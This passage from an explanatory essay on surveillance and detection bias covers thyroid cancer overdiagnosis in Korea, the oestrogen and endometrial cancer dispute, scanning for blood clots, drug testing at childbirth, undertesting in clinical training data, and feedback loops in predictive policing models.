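| Surgical complications lasting beyond a month, 2012, per 100,000 | 15.3 | 20.6 |
| Deaths a year, 2011–2015, per 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The richest fifth had more than twice the screening and 1.7 times the diagnoses, but fewer deaths. The same comparison for lung cancer and stroke, which doctors seldom overdiagnose, was a check on whether rich Koreans were simply sicker. The rich had lower rates of both diseases and of death from them.

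The rich may have died less often partly because screening caught their cancers early, but the national figures suggest at most a small benefit. Deaths fell from 1.0 per 100,000 people a year in 2006–2010 to 0.8 in 2011–2015, while average annual diagnoses rose from about 73 to 95 per 100,000. Even if screening caused the whole decline in deaths, it would have prevented roughly one death for every hundred extra diagnoses.

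After doctors in Korea publicly criticised the scans in 2014, diagnoses fell sharply. They fell fastest among the rich, from 148.3 per 100,000 in 2012 to 73.4 in 2015. If the scans had been saving many lives, deaths should eventually have risen after fewer people were scanned.

*Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that thyroid cancer killed 0.76 per 1,000 patients per year of follow-up among those diagnosed in 2013, and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. These rates are per patient, whereas the earlier figures counted deaths in the whole population. When doctors stop finding harmless tumours, the remaining patients are sicker on average, so the death rate per patient rises even if no more people die.

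That effect probably doesn't account for the whole rise. Diagnoses fell by a little under half, which would roughly double the death rate per patient, but the rate more than tripled. The follow-up ended in 2019, so it covered the 2018 patients for two years at most, and the most aggressive cancers kill soonest. Kim and colleagues also suggest that doctors may now overlook some high-risk patients. They acknowledge that earlier studies found the death rate in the general population still falling after 2014. That rate is the better test of whether the scans were saving lives.

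The United States shows a similar pattern. Welch and Fisher (2017), in *Income and Cancer Overdiagnosis*, compared counties with a median household income above $75,000 with counties below $40,000 for four cancers that doctors find more often when they look harder: breast cancer, prostate cancer, thyroid cancer and melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. Diagnoses rose far more in the rich counties, while the combined death rate was similar in both. Rich people may truly get more of some of these cancers, since late childbearing raises the risk of breast cancer and sunny holidays raise the risk of melanoma. But better treatment would then have to offset the extra disease closely enough to keep death rates similar, which would be quite a coincidence.

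In medicine, heavy exposure to scrutiny can be a privilege that harms those who have it. The poor avoid some unnecessary operations but also miss examinations that would have helped them.

### The oestrogen dispute

In the 1970s several American research teams reported that women who took oestrogen around and after the menopause were much more likely to develop endometrial cancer, which affects the lining of the womb. Horwitz and Feinstein (1978), in *Alternative Analytic Methods for Case-Control Studies of Estrogens and Endometrial Cancer*, suspected that detection bias explained most of the link. Oestrogen can cause bleeding, which sends a woman to her doctor, who takes a tissue sample and finds a small cancer. A woman with the same cancer who took no oestrogen might never bleed, and so would not be tested.

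They tested the idea with two case-control studies, which compare the past drug use of people who have a disease (the cases) with that of people who don't (the controls). With conventional controls, the odds of endometrial cancer were about 12 times as high for oestrogen users as for non-users. When both groups consisted of women who had been through the same diagnostic procedures, the odds were 1.7 times as high.

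Comparing only women whom doctors have examined equally has a flaw, though it seems fair. If oestrogen causes bleeding, and bleeding is the reason for the examination, then the women who were examined and found healthy will include unusually many oestrogen users. The controls then resemble the cases in their oestrogen use because of how the researchers chose them.

Hulka, Grimson and colleagues (1980), in *"Alternative" controls in a case-control study of endometrial cancer and exogenous estrogen*, compared 256 women with endometrial cancer to three sets of controls: 316 women who had undergone dilatation and curettage (a scraping of the womb lining), 224 other gynaecology patients and 321 women from the community. Among white women, long or recent oestrogen use raised the risk of cancer when the controls were the other gynaecology patients or the community women. The extra risk disappeared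 when the controls were the women who had undergone dilatation and curettage. Those women had used oestrogen more often than any other group, including the cancer patients.

The pattern of bleeding helps explain why. Bleeding had brought in 92% of the cancer patients, and it was no more common among those who took oestrogen. Cancer of the womb lining usually causes symptoms with or without the drug, so there were probably few of the silent cancers that Horwitz and Feinstein's argument depended on. Among the women who had the scraping, however, bleeding was associated with oestrogen use, so Hulka and colleagues found detection bias in the controls that were meant to remove it.

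Advanced cancers offer another test, because extra examinations might turn up otherwise hidden small tumours but can't easily explain an excess of widespread disease. *Endometrial cancer and estrogen use* (1979), a study of 451 cases and 888 controls, reported a sixfold risk for oestrogen users overall and a fourfold risk of advanced cancer, though the estimate for advanced cancer was imprecise. *Risk of localized and widespread endometrial cancer* (1985) provided firmer evidence. Among women who had taken oestrogen for at least a year, the rate of localised cancer was 5.2 times that of non-users, and the rate of widespread cancer was 3.1 times. The risk remained high more than ten years after women stopped taking the drug, when any bleeding it caused should have been long over.

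Detection bias may account for some of the gap between 5.2 and 3.1, but oestrogen may also cause tumours that are milder than usual. *Survival among women with endometrial cancer*, which followed 363 patients in Washington State, is compatible with either explanation. Four years after diagnosis, survival was slightly better among oestrogen users than among women of the same age in the general population, and about 10% worse among patients who had not taken oestrogen. Looking harder does inflate a risk, as the sceptics argued, but they overestimated its effect in thinking that it could account for nearly all of this one.

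### Hospitals that look for blood clots

After surgery or a serious injury, blood clots can form in the deep veins of the legs, a condition called deep vein thrombosis. If a clot breaks loose and lodges in the lungs, it causes a pulmonary embolism, which can kill. Many clots cause no symptoms, so a hospital's recorded clot rate depends on how often staff scan patients who seem well. US agencies have treated that rate as a measure of the hospital's quality.

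Haut, Noll and colleagues (2007), in *Can increased incidence of deep vein thrombosis (DVT) be used*, studied 21,961 patients at one trauma centre, which adopted a written guideline on scanning in 1998. Scans rose from 20.9 to 81.5 per 1,000 admissions, and reported clots rose from 0.7 to 7.0. Clots increased tenfold while scans increased only fourfold, so if each scan had been as likely to find a clot as before, extra scanning would explain only part of the rise. The guideline may have steered scans towards patients at higher risk. Some of the increase in clots may also have been real, because pulmonary embolisms rose from 0.7 to 3.2 per 1,000, though the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

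Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, used insurance claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 US hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and reported 5.0 clots per 1,000. The quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and reported 13.5 clots. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality were slightly better at giving patients preventive treatment but reported more clots, 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8.

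Hospitals whose patients develop more clots will order more scans, so cause could also run the other way. Critics objected in particular that claims data are too crude to adjust for how sick patients were. *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014) repeated the analysis with detailed clinical records from 208 hospitals. The gap was smaller but remained, with clot rates of 1.13% in the hospitals that scanned least and 1.92% in those that scanned most.

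Comparing hospitals with different scanning policies gives stronger evidence, because a policy is less likely to depend on how ill the patients are. *Determining the magnitude of surveillance bias* (Shackford, Cipolle and colleagues, 2016) compared two trauma centres whose patients had similar injuries and similar risks of clotting. One centre routinely scanned patients repeatedly, and the other scanned only those with symptoms. The odds of a clot diagnosis were 5.3 times higher at the first centre, but 0.4% of patients at each had a pulmonary embolism. Routine scans seem to have found many clots that didn't matter, but with only about three embolisms at one centre and two at the other, the study can't show whether scanning prevents them.

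The same variation affects research on treatments. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (Mohan, Guru and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of patients who received clot-preventing drugs after a severe brain injury. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients where they scanned only on suspicion, 15.1% where they also did a routine scan about a week after admission, and 20.7% where they scanned twice a week. Researchers who ignored this in a drug trial could easily mistake a difference in scanning for a difference between drugs.

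The consequence for hospitals was partly financial, because US insurers were preparing to tie payments to clot rates. HealthExec's *JAMA commentary* reports the remedy that Elliott Haut and Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University proposed in 2011. They wanted guidelines to state which patients to scan, by what method and how often. Where such scanning would cost too much or put patients at risk, they wanted assessors to check whether the patients who developed clots had received the right preventive care.

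### Drug tests at childbirth

Hospitals test the urine of some pregnant women for drugs, and sometimes the urine or first stool of newborns. In many US states, a positive result can lead to a report to child welfare officials, who may investigate.

Chasnoff and colleagues (1990) tested urine from 715 women starting prenatal care in Pinellas County, Florida, whether or not their doctors suspected drug use. Tests were positive for 15.4% of white women and 14.1% of Black women, yet Black women were about ten times as likely to be reported to the health authorities for using drugs or alcohol in pregnancy. Because the researchers had tested everyone, they could show that a difference in drug use did not explain the gap in reports. The gap came from health workers' decisions about whom to test and whom to report.

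Jarlenski and colleagues (2023) examined the records of 37,860 patients who gave birth in a Pennsylvania health system. Among patients with no recent history of substance use, staff tested 6.9% of Black patients and 4.7% of white patients for drugs. Black patients' tests were no more likely to come back positive than white patients' tests. If 5% of tests on drug-free women of either race are falsely positive, these testing rates would produce about 345 false positives per 100,000 drug-free Black women and 235 per 100,000 drug-free white women.

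The usual urine drug test is quick and cheap, and it detects families of similar molecules. Some blood pressure medicines that doctors prescribe in pregnancy can set off the test for amphetamines. Poppy seeds can leave enough morphine in the urine to set off the test for opiates. Mass spectrometry, a slower laboratory method, identifies the exact substance and removes most confusions between drugs, but it can't always show whether the morphine came from poppy seeds or a painkiller.

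The Marshall Project, a criminal justice news organisation, reported in 2024 that studies had found false positive rates as high as 50% for these urine screens. That figure must be the share of positive results that are wrong, not the share of drug-free women who test positive, because only about 15% of everyone tested in the Florida study had a positive result. The Marshall Project found no state that required hospitals to confirm a positive screen before reporting a family. In one case, officials took a newborn from a mother in California who had eaten a salad containing poppy seeds.

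Without routine confirmation, a hospital can't learn its own error rate. This is another case of verification bias, and here a mistake may separate a mother from her baby for days or weeks. Even if investigators clear the family, the agency may keep a record that can count against the mother at her next delivery.

### Untested patients as training data

Hospitals also use software to predict which patients will develop a dangerous condition. Developers train it on old records, each of which needs a label showing whether the patient had the condition. A record contains a real label only if a doctor ordered a test for the condition, and developers often assume that untested patients were healthy.

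In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) coined the term *disparate censorship* for this problem. Doctors test some groups of patients more often than others, so some groups have more missing labels. If the groups are equally ill, the less-tested group has more sick people recorded as healthy, and software trained on those records learns the error.

Suppose a hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients, each with 100 who have a blood infection, and a test that is always right. Doctors test 90 of the infected patients in the first group and 60 in the second, so the records show 90 infections and 60. If software trained on these records can tell the groups apart, even indirectly through addresses or past visits, it will estimate that patients in the second group have two-thirds the risk of similar patients in the first. The hospital will then treat fewer of them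 in time. An audit against the same records will find the predictions accurate for both groups.

The error takes another form when the software can't tell the groups apart. Suppose it correctly flags 80% of sick patients in each group. In the second group, 40 sick patients carry a healthy label, so an audit will count 32 correct flags as false positives, compared with only 8 in the first group. The auditor will conclude that the software raises too many false alarms about the second group, when the problem is that doctors tested too few of its patients. Raising the threshold for that group in response will make its patients' treatment worse.

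Dropping untested patients from the data helps only if the records contain everything that led doctors to order a test. If a doctor ordered one because a patient looked grey, and nobody wrote that down, the software will learn from patients who were sicker than their records suggest. A hospital could solve this by testing a random sample of patients, though that would mean extra needle sticks and expense. Police databases have the same gap because they don't record offences that nobody looked for.

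### How epidemiologists catch the bias

The most common method compares a count that depends heavily on how hard doctors look with one that doesn't. Deaths are hard to miss, so if diagnoses of a cancer rise sharply while deaths from it stay flat, doctors are probably finding more harmless tumours. Counts of late-stage cancer can serve the same purpose as deaths, because it usually causes symptoms whether or not anyone screens for it.

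*Population Health Monitoring and Surveillance Bias* (Tancredi et al., 2025) tries to quantify this comparison using Swiss cancer records from 1989 to 2021. It divides the yearly change in diagnoses by the yearly change in deaths and takes the logarithm of the result, ignoring its sign. A score above 1.6, meaning that diagnoses changed more than five times as fast as deaths, counts as high bias. Melanoma scored 2.8 throughout. Prostate cancer scored 1.6 while a new blood test was spreading in the 1990s, 0.6 from 2004 to 2011 as doctors cut back on the test, and 2.4 from 2011 to 2014, when guidelines discouraged it and diagnoses dropped sharply.

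Lung cancer was the comparison case and should have scored close to zero, because smoking largely drives its diagnoses. It scored 1.1, which counts as moderate bias. Tancredi suggests that better treatment cut deaths while diagnoses changed less. This shows the method's main weakness, which is that it assumes deaths follow the true rate of disease. A good new drug can lower deaths when the rate of disease is unchanged and doctors are looking for it as hard as before.

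The score has other problems. When deaths barely change, the method divides by a number close to zero, so melanoma got a very high score even though the yearly changes in diagnoses and deaths differed by less than one per 100,000. The method also compares diagnoses and deaths from the same years, although deaths may follow diagnoses by several years. Because it ignores whether rates rise or fall, a cancer whose diagnoses rose exactly as fast as its deaths fell would score zero, meaning no bias, although the two trends were moving apart. Death records can also be inaccurate, as in Switzerland before 1995, when officials listed cancer as the cause of many deaths simply because the certificate mentioned a tumour.

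The Korean comparison with lung cancer and stroke is a *negative control*, a check on an outcome that the suspected bias shouldn't affect. It works only if the bias really doesn't affect the chosen disease, and lung scans for people without symptoms could eventually make lung cancer unsuitable. Researchers can also adjust for how many examinations each person had, if those were recorded. Careless adjustment can mislead, as the oestrogen dispute shows, because the drug under study was itself one of the reasons for the examinations. In trials, investigators can schedule the same tests for everyone and keep assessors from knowing who received which treatment. Catalog of Bias cites a review in which assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect by 36% on average, measured as an odds ratio.

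Testing a random sample of the population comes closest to removing the bias at its source. In Switzerland, researchers tested the blood of randomly chosen adults for coronavirus antibodies, so the results did not depend on who had sought a test. Tancredi compared these surveys with official counts in the canton of Fribourg. Confirmed cases badly understated the early waves, when few people could get tested, while hospital admissions and deaths were more consistent. Antibody surveys were the least biased measure until vaccines arrived, after which a positive result no longer showed that a person had caught the virus.

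## Models of policing that learns from its own patrols

Police know about many offences only because an officer was there to see them, so a force that uses its records to plan patrols will look hardest where it looked before. It can't easily tell how well its patrols match the crime in each street, because nobody knows how much crime happens there. In a model, the researcher sets the true amount of crime and can measure how far the patrols stray from it.

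An early version of the argument concerned groups of people rather than streets. In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt objected to using statistics to choose whom police search and whom courts punish. One of his objections was the *ratchet effect*, a "disproportionality that grows over time" (quoted in Diggit Magazine), in which a group's share of the people police catch rises further and further above its share of the people who offend.

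Suppose two groups are equally large, and 6% of one and 5% of the other carry drugs. Police make 1,000 searches a year and split them evenly in the first year, so they catch 30 carriers in the first group and 25 in the second. The first group has 54.5% of the arrests, which is also its share of the carriers. Each year after that, the police divide their searches in proportion to the previous year's arrests. The first group's share of arrests rises to 59% in the second year, and the ratio between the two groups' arrests grows by 20% every year. By the tenth year, although nobody's behaviour has changed, the first group accounts for 86% of arrests, and its innocent members are about five times as likely as the other group's to be searched.

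The police in this example treat a count of arrests as a count of offenders, when it also depends on how many people they searched. Dividing arrests by searches would give 6% and 5% every year. (A force that wanted as many arrests as possible would then search only the first group, which is a separate problem.)

Harcourt also argued that accurate profiling can increase crime, because people respond to it. Suppose a city has 20,000 people in a minority and 80,000 in the majority, and police move searches from the majority to the minority. If the share of people carrying contraband falls from 8% to 7% in the minority and rises from 6% to 6.5% in the majority, the city has 200 fewer carriers in the minority but 400 more in the majority. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in a review of the book that the result depends on the relative size of the groups and on each group's *elasticity*,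 meaning how strongly its offending responds to policing.

Critics accepted Harcourt's arithmetic more readily than his assumptions. Peter Moskos, another reviewer, found the argument about rising crime intriguing in theory but less convincing in practice, because it holds only if policing deters Black people less than white people. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018) objects that the ratchet argument assumes no deterrence at all. Harcourt's two arguments are in tension, since the ratchet argument is strongest if nobody responds to searches and the argument about rising crime requires people to respond. Harcourt acknowledged that police search records do not measure how much each group offends or how it responds, so the data could not settle the matter.

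### An urn with two colours of ball

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem about where police are sent, using a model in which one officer covers two areas, A and B, and visits one each day. An urn holds a red ball for every crime recorded in A and a black ball for every crime recorded in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

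A crime that enters the record this way is a *discovered incident*, meaning the police know about it because an officer was present. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) gives the example of an offence found during a stop and search. A *reported incident* is one that the public brings to the police, wherever the officers happen to be. The basic urn contains only discovered incidents. The goal is for each area's share of the patrols to match its share of the crime.

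Suppose first that the areas are identical, with a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to either, so that patrols should be split evenly. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the first find is in A, the officer will then go to A on two days out of three, and will make more finds there. Nothing in the model corrects this imbalance. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about urns to show that the long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a beta distribution, whose density at a share x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1), where a and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls.

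If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one of two identical areas will end up with more than three-quarters of them. If it starts with 60 red balls for area A and 40 black ones for area B, perhaps because officers used to prefer A, A's long-run share will probably lie between 50% and 70%. The old preference persists indefinitely, and each year's new records seem to confirm it.

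If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, patrols should divide 48% to 52%. But if a share x of patrols goes to A, then A's share of the new balls is 10x / (10x + 11(1 − x)), which is smaller than x as long as both areas are patrolled. A gets 47.6% of new balls when it has 50% of patrols, 28% when it has 30%, and 9.2% when it has 10%. A's share of patrols therefore keeps falling, and in the long run every patrol goes to B.

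The long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear, though. In this urn, A's count grows roughly as B's count raised to the power 10/11. If both start at 100 crimes, B's count must grow about 2,000-fold before it is twice A's, which would take thousands of years for a lone officer who makes a find every ten days. Over any realistic period, the starting record and early luck matter more than the difference between 10% and 11%. The runaway is much faster when the true rates differ widely. It is also much faster when the software discards old crimes, because new finds shift a small record more easily than a large one.

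### Adding the crimes that people report

Real police records also include calls from the public, which arrive from both areas every day. Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight w_d and reported ones a weight w_r, with the two weights adding up to 1. Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which a visiting officer discovers crimes, and r_A and r_B the rates at which residents report them. If B has more crime, A's long-run share of patrols is

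x = ν − √(ν² − w_r × r_A / Δ),

where Δ = w_d × (d_B − d_A) and ν = 1/2 + w_r × (r_A + r_B) / (2Δ).

Suppose the true crime rates are 0.3 in A and 0.6 in B, both weights are 0.5, and officers and residents both reveal crime at exactly its true rate. A has a third of the crime, so it should get 33% of the patrols. In the formula, Δ is 0.15, ν is 2 and w_r × r_A / Δ is 1, so x = 2 − √3 and A gets only about 27%.

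Following the records day by day gives the same answer. If the officer spends a third of days in A, then A gains 0.15 entries a day from residents and 0.05 from the officer, while B gains 0.30 and 0.20. A's share of new entries is 0.20 out of 0.70, or 29%, so its share of patrols starts to fall. It stops falling at 27%, where A's share of patrols equals its share of new entries.

The result depends heavily on the weight given to discovered incidents.

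| Weight on discovered incidents | Share of new records that officers discovered | A's share of patrols (should be 33.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 37% | 26.8% |
| 75% | 64% | 18.4% |
| 90% | 85% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first row resembles ordinary crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police on the scene make about 6%. When police make so few of the reports, the feedback loop shifts less than one patrol in a hundred. Drug possession belongs nearer the bottom of the table, because the people involved seldom call the police.

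If residents of two areas report crime at the same rate, their reports also pull patrols back towards an even split, however lopsided the starting record was. Ensign and colleagues conclude that reported incidents can weaken a runaway loop but not remove it, since some distortion remains whenever the model also counts incidents discovered by patrols and the areas' crime rates differ. They add that a force would want predictions precisely when crime rates differ.

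### Discounting what officers find in familiar places

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that changes only the data going into the software. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the crime to the urn only if that ball's colour differs from the first. If 90% of the balls are black, the colour for B, a crime discovered in B has a 10% chance of being added and one discovered in A has a 90% chance.

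Let x be A's share of the balls in the urn, and let λ_A and λ_B be the true crime rates in A and B. A red ball is added only if police visit A, find a crime there and then draw a second ball that is black, so the probability is x × λ_A × (1 − x). The probability of adding a black ball is (1 − x) × λ_B × x. The ratio of these probabilities is λ_A to λ_B, because the factor x(1 − x) cancels. New balls therefore arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates whatever the urn contains, and the urn's contents drift towards that ratio.

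If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, and 90% of patrols go to B, the officer finds 0.010 crimes a day in A and 0.099 in B. After the second draw, 0.0090 and 0.0099 remain, a ratio of 10 to 11, but the force ignores about five in every six crimes that the officer finds. Weighting crimes less where patrols are more frequent has the same effect without discarding any. A clinic that biopsies only some of its patients can correct its figures in the same way.

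When the record includes incidents reported by residents as well as those discovered by officers, Ensign and colleagues discount only the discovered incidents, because residents' calls do not depend on where the officer went. They count all reports in full, including those from the area the officer did not visit.

The correction works only if officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers in B record minor offences that officers in A ignore, B's discovery rate is higher, and the correction will preserve the difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if reported or discovered incidents do not reflect true crime.

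### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's software on real records. PredPol, a company later called Geolitica, sold US police forces a program that predicts the next day's crime in each small square of a map. It adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. The predicted rate in a square is μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)), where μ is the square's usual rate and the sum runs over past crimes there, each at a time tᵢ. Each crime raises the prediction by an amount that depends on θ, and the increase fades at a rate set by ω.

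To estimate drug crime without using police data, Lum and Isaac combined a 2011 national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Their estimates spread drug use fairly evenly across the city. Police records for 2010, however, showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income districts as elsewhere.

They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent targeted patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and to people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, though estimated drug use was about equal across races. The software reproduced the pattern already in its data, without any feedback loop.

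In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac produced a feedback loop. Each day they added 20% to the crimes observed in every square the algorithm had targeted, and fed the extra crimes back into the software. The gap between the predicted rates in targeted squares and the rest kept growing. Lum and Isaac chose the 20% themselves, so the simulation shows that finding extra crime in targeted squares would produce a loop, but not how much extra crime real patrols find.

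Vendors objected that the study did not resemble their products. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) gives PredPol's reply that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests in its predictions. The makers of HunchLab, a rival program, said that theirs covered property and violent crime and relied on victims' reports. Lum and Isaac responded in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked. They said they chose drug crime because they could compare it with the health survey, and that their records also included incidents that ended without an arrest. They argued that any record with uneven coverage would cause the same problem.

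That answer only partly meets the objection. Uneven coverage will distort predictions, as they say, but the loop occurs only if patrols add records, and burglary victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. The baseline also has a weakness, because a national survey could not reveal a neighbourhood where people use more drugs than their age, sex, race and income would suggest. Even so, drug use would have to vary enormously between streets to explain a 200-fold gap.

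Ensign and colleagues tested their urn model on the same Oakland data. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, with the second-highest, 379, and then with a randomly chosen area that had 7. Estimated drug use differed much less, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. Based on those estimates, the top area should have received 56.7% of patrols in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. When the model was updated only with discovered incidents, it eventually sent every patrol to the top area. Giving discovered and reported incidents equal weight reduced the error but did not remove it, and the correction brought patrols to about the right shares.

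Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol itself through a simulated year 300 times, training it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without filtering, its predictions varied widely from run to run. When the researchers filtered the incidents as in their urn model, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct split.

### Victims who do not call the police in Bogotá

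Akpinar and colleagues simulated a program like PredPol that learns only from crimes victims report, as vendors say their programs do. They found a large bias even without a feedback loop from patrols.

Akpinar and colleagues started with a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in the 19 urban districts of Bogotá. Depending on the district, between 5% and 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the previous half-year, and between 13% and 33% of victims had told the police. The researchers generated six years of artificial crime to match the survey, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained one model on every crime and another on only the reported ones. Each day, each model chose as hot spots the 50 square kilometres where it predicted the most crime.

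Usaquén had the highest victimization rate and the lowest reporting rate, 13%. The model trained on reports chose only 20.4% as many hot spots there as the true crime pattern justified. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it chose 126.1% as many as were justified. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% reported, a square kilometre had to have 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model chose it as a hot spot. These errors are probably close to the smallest this design can produce, because Akpinar and colleagues generated the crimes with the same kind of model that they then fitted.

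Knowing the reporting rates did not fully solve the problem. Akpinar and colleagues divided each prediction by the district's reporting rate, which gave most districts about the right number of hot spots but often put them in the wrong places. Chance affects which crimes get reported, so a square with few reports may have had little crime or an unusually large share of unreported crime. Scaling every prediction in a district by the same number can't distinguish the two. Fixing that would require a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

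These results matter for the urn model because Ensign and colleagues treated reports as a true measure of crime. In the earlier example, areas A and B have crime rates of 0.3 and 0.6. If victims in B report only half of the crimes against them, both areas produce 0.3 reports. Patrols based on reports alone would then split evenly, though B has twice as much crime. With equal weights on discovered and reported incidents, A's share of patrols settles at 38%, closer to its 33% share of crime. The two biases push in opposite directions here, so counting the crimes that patrols discover partly makes up for those that victims don't report. In this case, an operator who removed discovered incidents to prevent a feedback loop would make the allocation worse.

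No one can safely guess which areas under-report crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. They also found in earlier research no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and its reporting rate.

### Random crime and Kent-style data

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, asked whether PredPol's algorithm would create hot spots where none existed. They scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares. The simulated police recorded a baseline of about 30% of crimes, and a larger share in squares where the algorithm predicted more crime, because the researchers assumed that more officers would find more crime.

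By day 48 the squares had separated into a heavily policed group and a lightly policed one, although actual crime was random throughout. A square that happened to have a few busy days attracted officers, whose extra records kept the prediction high. The split was visible by day 10 in some runs. It did not appear when the public reported a larger share of crime and officers' own records added little, which agrees with the top row of the table above.

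Chapman and colleagues attribute this bias to the choice of model and say it needs no biased data. In their final test, however, when patrols added no records, the algorithm correctly treated random crime as background. This suggests the narrower conclusion that the loop needs both an algorithm that responds to recent records and officers who add to them.

Chapman and colleagues also tried a more realistic crime pattern, which they call Kent-like, using police data from Hackney. The paper places Hackney in Kent, although it is a London borough. The feedback loop was weaker, but the predictions barely matched true crime, and they call the result inconclusive. The reason is probably that the real data had very few crimes, which left the algorithm little to learn from. One of their artificial runs had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every square.

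### Hot spots without the software in Baltimore

Police looked for hot spots long before they bought predictive software. In Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, Lum said old-fashioned pins on a map were preferable because people can see what the data are and where they came from. But Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, found in simulations that hot-spot policing also creates feedback loops.

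One study used recorded crimes in Baltimore to simulate 300 days of policing from 1 January 2019, placing officers each day by one of three methods. The first was PredPol. The other two represented traditional hot-spot policing, in which analysts map where recorded crimes are densest. One of these used the past month of records, and the other used a longer history that began with a year of records. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, two had a 75% chance, and each further officer halved the remaining chance of missing it.

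Semsar and colleagues ran every method in eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes covered (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and the data (detected crimes alone or together with public reports of 40% of crimes). The table shows how many of the eight settings produced a worsening trend over the 300 days.

| Measure that worsened | PredPol | Hot spots, past month | Hot spots, longer history |
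|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of police numbers between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in average police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

PredPol's bias grew in more settings, but PredPol started from a better position. On average over the 300 days, it detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police relative to crime in six. Semsar and colleagues warn that a longer run might reverse the ranking. They stopped at 300 days because real crime patterns also shift over time, and they could not have separated that shift from the effects of the feedback loop.

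When the methods used all crime records, patrols in most settings unexpectedly moved towards White neighbourhoods as the days passed. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, they moved towards Black ones. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. The neighbourhoods that PredPol most often over-policed on all crime records, meaning that their share of police exceeded their share of crime, included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White, and Sandtown-Winchester, which is mostly Black.

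The Baltimore findings therefore don't contradict those from Oakland. A feedback loop amplifies existing differences in recorded crime, and the places with the most drug arrests in Oakland differed from those with the most recorded crime of all kinds in Baltimore. But Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so their simulation could not show whether police had missed more crime in White neighbourhoods before 2019. They also gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so the simulation could not reproduce the bias that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá.

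### When patrols change crime

All these models fix the amount of crime in advance, so patrols can find offences but not prevent them. Police send officers to hot spots mainly to prevent crime, so this is the assumption most worth relaxing.

Suppose that areas A and B would have crime rates of 10% and 11% if patrols were split evenly, and that patrols deter crime, so that moving ten percentage points of patrols into one area cuts its rate by half a point and raises the other's by the same amount. When B has 60% of the patrols, both rates are 10.5% and patrols stop shifting toward B. B then has 60% of the patrols but half of the crime, so its residents are still more exposed to police than they would be under proportional policing. If deterrence were less than a fifth as strong, the rates would never meet and B would still end up with every patrol.

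Field trials have produced different estimates of how much patrols deter crime. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) reports that, in a large experiment in Bogotá, an 84% increase in patrolling had negligible direct effects on crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh, where serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers there made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols, so they added very few discovered incidents to the data that could drive a feedback loop.

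Patrols may also affect how much crime people report. In *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivia, the chance that a victim reports a crime depends partly on trust in institutions. A reform that increases trust in the police can therefore raise recorded crime even if actual crime does not rise. If heavy patrolling reduces trust, an over-policed area will produce fewer reports, which weakens the feedback loop but also hides real victims. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) addresses such unknowns by running a simulation under many combinations of settings and ranking which settings most affect long-term fairness. Predictive policing is one of its test cases.

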